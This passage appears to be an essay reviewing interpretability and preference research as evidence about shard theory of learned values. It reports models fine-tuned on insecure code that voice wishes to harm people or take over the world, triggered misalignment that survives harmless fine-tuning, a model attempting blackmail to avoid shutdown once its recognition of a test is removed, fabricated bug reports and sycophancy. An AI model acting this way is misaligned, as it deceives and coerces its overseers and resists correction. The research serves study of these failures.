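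Two other networks were trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square or within a 2 × 2 block there. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right area. Only networks trained with the cheese in more varied positions developed a cheese-seeking influence that worked elsewhere in the maze. Training could therefore produce the proxy goal of reaching the corner either alone or alongside the intended goal of reaching the cheese, depending on how often it separated the two.

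About halfway through the main network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that is roughly a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high values mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese somewhere else, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect many decisions, mainly by carrying the cheese's position. In the 60 per cent of cases where the move did not change, the new position may have been down the same path, or the network's tendency to head for the corner may have been stronger.

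Editing the channels by hand also redirected the mouse. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to 5.5 often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and computed the typical probability of a correct move along the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they made smaller edits to all eleven. Because these probabilities multiply, the chance of making every move correctly over a ten-step route would roughly double, from about 1.3 per cent with one channel to 2.6 per cent with eleven.

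Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other cheese-tracking parts that the researchers did not find. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the corner. This suggests that the pull of the corner still influenced the same decisions and competed with the edited channels.

The removal tests gave more mixed results. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares, so the cheese was often decisive, but adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. The network's ordinary corner-seeking may therefore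 not depend on that vector.

One reader suggested that the best-studied of the eleven channels encodes only the network's belief about where the cheese is, not a motive to go there. This seems true of the cheese vector too, since subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Under Pope and Turner's definition, a cheese shard would also include whatever later computation turns this belief into a bid. The eleven channels are then inputs to one shard rather than eleven separate shards.

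*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, examines the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to moving up, down, left or right. When the cheese is outside the top-right block, these channels often indicate the way to the corner rather than to the cheese. The conflict between cheese and corner may already be resolved by that layer, or different channels may still correspond to different moves.

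This network has two main goals, and both seem to influence the same decisions. The influence of the cheese alone is spread over eleven known channels and an unknown number of others. Mini and colleagues accurately describe the goal representations as redundant and distributed, but this gives little support to Turner's picture of thousands of subshards with different interests, because the parts they found all track the cheese. The network was trained with only one kind of reward in one kind of maze, which put little pressure on it to form more goals.

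### Emergent misalignment

Language models train on far more varied material, and researchers have studied their internal influences most closely where training went wrong. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that the code is not what the fine-tuning puts into the model.

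Training on code changed many of a model's answers together, which is easier to explain if a few influences govern those answers than if thousands of unrelated shards do. The 2025 studies support the explanation with few influences. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Drori proposed applying to weight changes, to break a model's activations into features. Several "misaligned persona" features controlled the misaligned behaviour, and one for a "toxic persona" was especially effective. Researchers could use these features to steer the model towards misalignment or away from it. Misalignment of this kind also appeared after reinforcement learning, which is closer to Turner's training plan than imitation is.

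In the same year, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets developed nearly the same direction, according to a summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). The group later argued that training produces the broad change because the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

The strongest removal test comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data turned out to share a small set of directions, and the model had these directions before any fine-tuning. The researchers then intervened in several ways:

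| Intervention | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the shared directions kept out of the activations | 0.0% |
| The same, with the shared directions kept out of the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the shared directions added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

The model could not learn to be broadly misaligned while the researchers kept these directions out of its activations. This doesn't show that the directions govern an ordinary model's decisions, because they may be mostly inactive in such a model.

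The result for weight updates suggests that training produced the same activity through weight changes outside the shared directions. If many different weight changes can influence behaviour in the same way, Drori's method could count one shard several times.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get round a model's rules, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Yet steering a single feature could make a normal model behave in misaligned ways up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal.

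Steering can show that a feature affects a decision, but it reveals very little about the feature's ordinary share of the influence, because the same result could occur whether one feature governs the behaviour or many contribute to it. Suppose four features in a misaligned model each add 3 to a total, and the model gives a harmful answer if the total is above 10. The total is 12, and removing any one feature lowers it to 9, which prevents the harmful answer even though each feature has only a quarter of the influence. If the threshold is 8, removing one feature changes nothing. With either threshold, adding 11 units of a single feature to a normal model produces the harmful answer, and pushing one feature down by 12 units in the misaligned model prevents it.

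The rate of 27.7 per cent also means that the fine-tuned model usually didn't show the misalignment, so whatever influences favoured its normal answers were still there and usually prevailed. They might have competed with the harmful influences throughout each answer, or a few chance words at the start might have determined which character the model adopted for the rest of it. An average over many answers can't show which of these happened.

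*Knowingly Wrong* describes work from 2026 on models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or situations are present. Mixing harmless data into the training, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, made these models look safe in general tests, but prompts that resembled the original training data still brought out the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had earlier reported that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can reverse misalignment. The later results make it reasonable to suspect that such training sometimes leaves the harmful influence intact but dormant in most situations, as a shard can be.

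Vetter and colleagues also traced the harmful features to recurring stories about villains and domination in a collection of a million web documents. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers generated from them did. So training apparently has to strengthen such characters in the role the model takes when it answers, since having learned about them isn't enough.

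### When other parts compensate

Removal tests have a weakness too, because when researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. An early example came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, it predicts that the next word is "Mary". It copies the name mainly through a few of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. When researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name instead. Larger models also compensate, though usually only in part, and the amount varies from one text to another.

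Some of this compensation occurs because these networks rescale their activations. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 units in perpendicular directions. Their combined length is 5, so when the network rescales it to 1, the smaller contribution becomes 0.6. If researchers remove the larger component, the smaller contribution becomes 1 after rescaling, although the component still outputs 3 units.

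Self-repair can make a governing influence look unimportant. Suppose a diamond shard adds 5 to a plan's score, the other shards together subtract 2, and the agent carries out plans that score above zero. A backup circuit adds nothing while the diamond shard is active but adds 4 when that shard is removed. The plan scores 3 with the diamond shard and 2 without it, so the agent carries it out either way. By the removal test, the diamond shard isn't decisive, even though it normally supplies all the support for the plan. If researchers remove the diamond shard while holding the backup at its usual zero, the score is −2 and the agent rejects the plan.

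Holding the backup fixed shows what normally governs the decision, while letting it respond shows what would happen if further training destroyed the diamond shard. Backups would help an intended value survive, as Turner expected many subshards to do, but they would also make a proxy shard harder for trainers to remove.

The self-repair experiments tested word prediction, and it is unclear how often learned goals have backups. The maze network may contain an example. Subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking, and later layers could have compensated for the subtraction. But the vector may also have been a poor description of what normally draws the mouse to the corner.

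### Whether a persona is one influence or many

According to the persona selection model, training strengthens a whole character at a time, which would explain emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who puts security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training a model on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same answer suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. In one case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to give the number of US states as 38, as though the Assistant lived in the 19th century.

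There is good evidence that a character's traits are linked. Lu and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, found an "Assistant axis" in several models. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end of this axis seems to make the model stop identifying as an AI. Emotional conversations can also shift a model along the axis without changing its weights. If one direction controls so much, the Assistant might be a single dominant influence on every decision.

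But the traits can also be separated. Marks and colleagues describe another result, in which Chen and colleagues found one direction for evil, another for sycophancy and a third for making things up. They could break down the direction for evil into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Researchers can also make the Assistant sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic by adding only the corresponding feature.

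Even if training always strengthens a character's traits together, the shards behind those traits can favour different plans. Suppose a user asks an honest and discreet Assistant for the contents of its confidential instructions. Honesty favours a truthful answer, while discretion favours revealing nothing, and we can't tell which will prevail just from knowing that both belong to one character. Marks and colleagues recommend training the Assistant to say that it can't share the instructions, because training it to claim ignorance would favour a character who lies.

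A model might also switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine one that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers would be the same either way. If the model simulates Alice, an influence towards concealment overrides her usual honesty as she answers. Bob has no such conflict because he doesn't know the results, and whatever selected him has already determined what the model will say.

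Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one of their experiments, a text in the user's voice describes a coin toss that will assign either a harmless task or a plan to poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, the coin landed on the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The preference therefore affects text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the underlying model may have acquired a preference of its own.

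A persona is probably best understood as a bundle of influences whose strengths are linked. This link weakens Turner's bargaining argument, because selecting the wrong character could make many shards unintended at once.

### How many considerations reach a decision

A limit on how much an agent can consider at once might keep most of its shards out of any one decision. Global workspace theory proposes such a limit for people. It holds that most of the brain's processing runs in parallel and outside awareness, while a small selection enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a reader's unnoticed shift in posture with a deliberate plan about where to shop.

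*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind that summary, presents evidence for something similar in Claude models. The researchers first measured how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, on average over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Here h(layer, t) is the activations at a given layer and word position t, and t′ is t or a later position. Applying J and then the model's usual output step to the activations gives a ranked list of the words the model is ready to use, whether or not it goes on to use them. The method also gives each vocabulary word its own direction at each layer.

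In the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. These 25 directions may express far fewer than 25 ideas. For example, after reading only the word "shark", a model also had the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. When it read a long list of unrelated words, about six of the listed words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer.

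Changing a few of these directions can change a choice. In one test, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on whether the outcome had made it happy or sad. When the researchers swapped the directions for repeating and switching, the model's choice reversed in both cases. But these directions represent the result of a decision, and any number of influences could have contributed to it.

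The researchers also tested for a kind of compensation, in which later layers re-create a concept in the workspace after it has been changed elsewhere. They used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs. The model's representation of that step, here the spider, has a small part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part with that of another concept produced the answer for the new concept in 61 per cent of 90 cases, and replacing the outside part did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers also stopped the outside part from changing the workspace, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent, which showed that most of the outside part's effect had come from later layers re-creating the new concept in the workspace.

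Many tasks don't depend on the workspace. While a model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A reflexive shard might bypass the workspace in the same way, and a single concept in the workspace can affect many circuits at once. The workspace's small capacity therefore doesn't directly limit how many shards influence a decision. It might limit how many considerations a planner can weigh explicitly, which would matter most when an agent reflects on its own values.

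An influence can also be active in the workspace without determining the choice. The researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answer by selecting the option it had previously liked less, in choices such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The word "BUT" then became strongly active inside the model, but the model still argued for the forced option in 88 per cent of cases. If that activity is a bid against the option, counting only the shards that determine choices would miss it.

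*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a removal test involving a moral choice. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", which reflected the model's recognition that the situation was artificial. After that, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

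In the large majority of runs, the model still declined to blackmail, on the grounds that this was wrong whatever its own situation. So recognising the test was only occasionally decisive, and some other influence was usually enough to produce the same choice. Recognising a test is a belief rather than a value, but it could activate a shard for behaving well under observation. To find out whether the moral influence is decisive, researchers would have to remove it alone and then together with the recognition of the test.

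Another experiment came closer to removing a learned value. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and the model became more honest even without interruptions. On transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and now had to report on its progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" reversed most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25.

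A test with hidden instructions to deceive users gave a weaker result. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions of this kind raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so about three quarters of the gap between the two models remained. Because the researchers removed all the directions at once, neither result shows whether a few of them accounted for most of the effect.

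The method detects only concepts that have a one-word name, and the researchers don't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the workspace. A well-practised form of deception might bypass the workspace, as continuing a Spanish passage does. A shard could then govern a decision without appearing in the list of active words.

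## What choices reveal, in language models and in people

Even if the tools for looking inside a network miss a shard, that shard should still influence the agent's choices. Choices are also much easier to collect than activations. Researchers can get thousands of them from a language model without seeing its weights, and they can ask the same questions of people, whom shard theorists cite as their main evidence.

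Consistent choices don't show how many shards produced them. If the bids of a thousand shards are added together with fixed relative strengths, the result is a single utility function, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so the shards can choose as consistently as one shard would. Inconsistent choices don't show the number either, because they could come from several shards that activate in different contexts or from one shard whose planner makes mistakes.

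### Counting the considerations behind a choice

A better test varies several attributes of the options at once and measures how many of them affect the choice. Market researchers do this with conjoint analysis. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains, the method treats a product as a bundle of attributes and assumes that consumers choose the bundle with the largest sum of "part-worth utilities", one for each attribute.

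Turner's robot could face such choices between plans that yield more diamonds, include a game of chess or win human approval. Suppose these are worth 4, 3 and 2 to one robot and 6, 3 and 2 to a second. Both robots choose the diamonds over chess alone or approval alone. If a plan offers chess and approval together, worth 5, the first robot chooses it over the diamonds and the second doesn't. Only choices in which several attributes oppose the strongest one can tell these robots apart. The effective number of considerations is 2.8 for the first robot and 2.5 for the second, which barely reflects this difference.

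Conjoint analysis counts considerations, which may not correspond one-to-one with shards. A single shard could respond to all three attributes, and dozens of shards could track diamonds.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 language models in a simulated online shop. An agent saw two product pages and put one product in its cart. The researchers simultaneously varied the products' ratings and prices, the order of the pages, and nudges such as a line calling one product a best seller. Thirty people also made 50 choices each. Among the people, order changed the chance of choosing a product by an average of 4 percentage points, rating by 5, price by 9.4 and nudges by 9.9. Among the models, the largest effects exceeded 90 points.

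An effect of 90 percentage points raises a product's chance of being chosen from at most 10 per cent to at least 90 per cent, so a single attribute practically settles the decision. The ratings in a pair differed by at most 10 points in 100 and the prices by at most half. A person might reasonably regard such products as nearly equal. A model that nearly always picks the higher-rated one seems to be following a rule about which rating is higher, largely regardless of the size of the difference.

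The small average effects for people could hide individuals who each decided on a single attribute. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero even though price determined every choice. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found a related problem when language models stood in for human participants. The models matched people's preferences for single attributes fairly well but did not consistently reproduce the combinations people chose.

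A prompt can also make one consideration dominate a model's choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much models would pay for various features. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was assigned the role of a student, price alone perfectly predicted its choices. The paper considers its method unnecessary in this case because there are no trade-offs to estimate. Another model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, always preferred whichever option came first, a pattern that hardly counts as a value.

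### Utility Engineering and its critics

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of language models' preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether one utility function could describe those preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them answer "A" or "B". They typically asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

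They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. The preferences count as coherent if one set of means and variances also predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit.

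These predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Coin flips would produce cycles a quarter of the time. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

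Some of the results bear on the values handshake. GPT-4o's utility for different amounts of people's well-being closely followed a logarithmic curve, and such diminishing returns would let weak shards keep a share of the future. However, the statements described other people's lives, and a model might value resources under its own control differently. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence that models actively resist such changes.

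They also placed the questions inside long records of software repairs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version barely changed. This is close to the experiment needed to answer Wentworth, since the setting changes while the outcomes stay the same. But a software bug has little to do with kayaks or poverty, so it may not activate any shard that would affect the choice.

When a model had no clear preference between two options, it often gave the same letter, "A" or "B", even when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 preference, and the utilities then predict other choices much better. That supports their interpretation, but if influences on a choice add up, a weak habit of answering "A" would produce the same pattern, because the habit would determine the answer only when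 the stronger influences nearly cancelled.

Philosophers object that one can nearly always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. So in *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, each with more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing than the last. A model that prefers the fourth version to a rival outcome should also prefer the fifth to that rival. They compared 100 of these seven-version sets with 30 rivals each, and a comparison passed only if the model never chose a version over the rival less often than it chose the version before.

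On average, 59.5 per cent of comparisons passed. Yet the models chose the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when they directly compared two from the same ladder. A model could therefore rank the fifth version above the fourth and still choose it less often against the same rival. One explanation, from shard theory, is that different pairs of statements activate different shards.

The test is strict, though, because a single small dip counts as a failure. If the preference had an independent 92 per cent chance of not falling at each of a ladder's six steps, about 60 per cent of comparisons would pass. The preferences mostly rose as they should, and the best-fitting rising curve explained about 93 per cent of the variation. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would affect all topics equally, whereas models were much more consistent about life and species than about religion or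 personal freedom. But noise reverses a choice more easily when the options are close in value, so it could cause more failures on some topics than on others.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not improve steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, although developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a given person would pay for various items. If the person would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, a fair swap should include a 10-dollar payment. The models' answers were inconsistent, and no single utility function could faithfully reproduce them. These answers were estimates of someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about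 the models' own.

A more damaging criticism is that these preferences may govern only the answers to such questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models made coherent choices, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. They then asked each model to write something, such as an essay or a grant abstract, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

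Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons when the prompt stressed the importance of a good performance. Plainly harmful outcomes did affect the writing, and work done for them won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

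In shard theory's terms, an aversion to harm influences how hard the model works, while the model's ranking of countries or policies doesn't. The ranking might come from shards that activate when the model compares outcomes but not when it writes. Or it might reflect learned habits of answering, with no shard steering towards the outcomes. Either way, a coherent utility function fitted to forced choices may describe only a small part of what governs a model's behaviour.

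### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also repeat the same task and see whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. If a coding model always passes the same half of a set of tests and fails the rest, its incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, it has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.5.

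Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent they were, meaning that more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the the latter result was less clear. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than an agent's pursuit of the wrong goal.

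Spreading influence across many shards can make an agent more consistent, because independent variations in their small contributions mostly cancel out. This inconsistency therefore need not come from many competing shards. Hägele and colleagues saw the same cancellation when they averaged several attempts by o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same.

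One of their experiments shows that inconsistency doesn't require several values. They trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, so there was only one objective to learn. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

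Inconsistency therefore implies that something changes the outcome from one attempt to the next. The cause could be a close contest between two shards, or between two groups of a hundred shards, or an error in carrying out a plan that all the shards favour. The tasks can't distinguish these possibilities, because most have a correct answer and don't set values against each other. Nor do they test Wentworth's worry about faulty rewards. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate when the training objective is wrong, since more capable models would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

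Researchers can use a choice model to try to separate what an agent values from how carelessly it chooses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a language model is more likely to choose the options it values more, but sometimes picks at random. It combines choices from many economic tests because no single test can identify all of a model's social and environmental preferences. Without accounting for random choices, a researcher might mistake them for evidence of small shards.

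### Values in conflict

Other researchers set two values against each other and measure the trade-off. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe a study that borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. In this model, someone who has to comment on a friend's awful cake chooses words according to

U = ω₁ · (information) + ω₂ · (kindness) + ω₃ · (impression)

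where the last term is about how the speaker comes across, and the weights ω measure how much each goal matters.

In the original experiment with people, participants who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to describe a one-star cake with phrases like "not amazing". A speaker who cared only about being informative would have called it terrible, and one who cared only about being kind might have praised it. The compromise is good evidence that both goals influenced the same decision, because people following one goal at a time would have given some blunt replies and some flattering ones.

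Reasoning models generally put more weight on information than on kindness. When prompted to make someone feel good, models shifted their weights much more sharply than people do. They put a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on actually being informative or kind, a pattern the researchers identify with sycophancy. Murthy and Qian also report that, in models trained on human and machine feedback, the weights on these values changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method.

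The full paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), builds the three goals into its cognitive model. Fitting that model can therefore measure the balance between them, but it can't reveal a fourth goal or show that one of the three is a combination of smaller influences.

Larger tests cover many more values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values, and found that priorities differed systematically between model families. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of opposing values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and systematically varies the context of each conflict, which makes its design useful for testing shard theory.

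A model might learn a separate rule for each conflict between two values, or it might learn one strength for each value and use it in every conflict. With ten values, the first approach would require 45 rules, one for each pair, while the second would require only ten numbers. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested something like the second approach inside five models. They assigned each value a position on shared directions in the model's activations and used the difference between two values' positions to predict which would prevail.

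The average score for value pairs left out of training was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions were weaker when both values were protective. In one model, pushing the activations along these directions shifted the trade-off the intended way for all eight pairs tested. Values therefore seem to keep part of their strength from one conflict to the next, as shards with stable bids would, but much of each decision depends on something else.

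*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. It therefore presents the same conflict in several forms, from a one-word answer to a long task with tools. A model may show different priorities when it answers a questionnaire than when it acts, as Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks also suggest.

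### One reason or many in people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people weigh many considerations or rely on one. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best. To decide which of two options is better, someone using the rule looks at the most reliable cue first. If that cue favours one option, they choose that option and ignore everything else. Otherwise, they go on to the next cue. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) describes the rule as non-compensatory, because no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one. The paper also shows how a learner could arrive at the rule by trying out different orders of cues.

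A rival rule, tallying, counts how many cues favour each option, weighting them equally. Both rules ignore how much the options differ on each cue (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, 2026). A third rule, weighted addition, multiplies each cue by its reliability and adds up the results.

For example, suppose four experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 each recommend one of two products. The most reliable expert prefers A and the other three prefer B. Take-the-best chooses A. Tallying chooses B by three to one, and weighted addition chooses B by 2.1 to 0.9.

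All three can be versions of a single rule in which each expert's weight is the reliability raised to some power:

| Power | Weight for A | Weight for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tallying) | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 (weighted addition) | 0.90 | 2.10 | B |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | A |
| 10 (close to take-the-best) | 0.35 | 0.14 | A |

This rule came out of experiments reported in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026). Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues built a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments to tell them apart and revise the theories that fail. The system started with two theories, take-the-best and weighted addition, and ran ten online studies with 250 people. The best theory's prediction error fell from 0.093 to below 0.01 over five rounds.

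The system ended with two theories. In the first, the power differs from person to person, so some people rely almost entirely on the best cue while others use nearly all of them. In the second, people switch between take-the-best and a flexible form of weighted addition, with a probability that depends on the person. The form had to be flexible because people in some of the experiments weighed many cues heavily. The number of cues that matter seems to vary with the person and the situation, and perhaps from one choice to the next. Turner's picture of thousands of subshards sharing each decision may therefore fit only some human choices.

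In further experiments, experts gave numerical ratings instead of simple recommendations. Jagadish and colleagues found that each extra point mattered less to people as a rating rose, and they confirmed this with new participants. This can spread influence over more of the ratings. Suppose three equally reliable experts rate one product 5, 0 and 0 and another 0, 2 and 2. The plain sums are 5 and 4, so the product with the single high rating scores higher. If each rating counts by its square root, the sums are about 2.2 and 2.8, and the product with two moderate ratings scores higher.

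But these experiments are weaker evidence for shard theory than they might seem. The cues are all signs of a product's quality, so someone who weighs ten expert opinions may still have only one goal. The polite-speech experiment is closer to Turner's claim because honesty and kindness are different goals, though it involves only a few goals.

### Whether reasoning unifies a model

Some critics accept shard theory as an account of how people usually behave and how current language models decide, but expect it to fail as models become more intelligent and reflective. They think a system will by default become more coherent until it in effect maximises whichever goals won the competition, an outcome the theory doesn't rule out. A smarter network might also form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue reward. One commenter objected that a more agentic shard would eventually take control,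 but later noticed that a summary of shard theory lists this among the theory's own claims. On that reading, both sides expect a system's values to unify and disagree mainly about when this happens and which values survive.

Models that reason at length before answering make part of this testable now. Ajayi and colleagues ran their ladder test on six models with reasoning off and on. These are the percentages of comparisons that passed:

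| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made little difference to two other models and made GLM-4.5 less coherent. The gains tended to be larger on topics where a model was already fairly coherent. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out an existing order rather than creating one.

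The *Hot Mess* result seems to contradict this, because errors were more inconsistent when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of a close decision or a confused plan, much as people take longer over difficult choices.

A model's choices could also become more coherent while just as many shards govern them. For example, the model could use reasoning to settle on fixed exchange rates among forty values and keep all forty. Reasoning might even bring more shards into a decision, because each sentence the model writes becomes part of its context and could activate a shard that the question alone did not.

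The polite-speech results suggest the opposite. When the prompt told models to make someone feel good, the weights they gave to different goals changed most between no reasoning and a little reasoning, so reasoning seems to have strengthened the goal that the prompt already favoured. Researchers could test whether this is general by varying many attributes at once, with reasoning off and on, in several settings. If the critics are right, one attribute should increasingly outweigh all the others combined, and it should be the same attribute in every setting.
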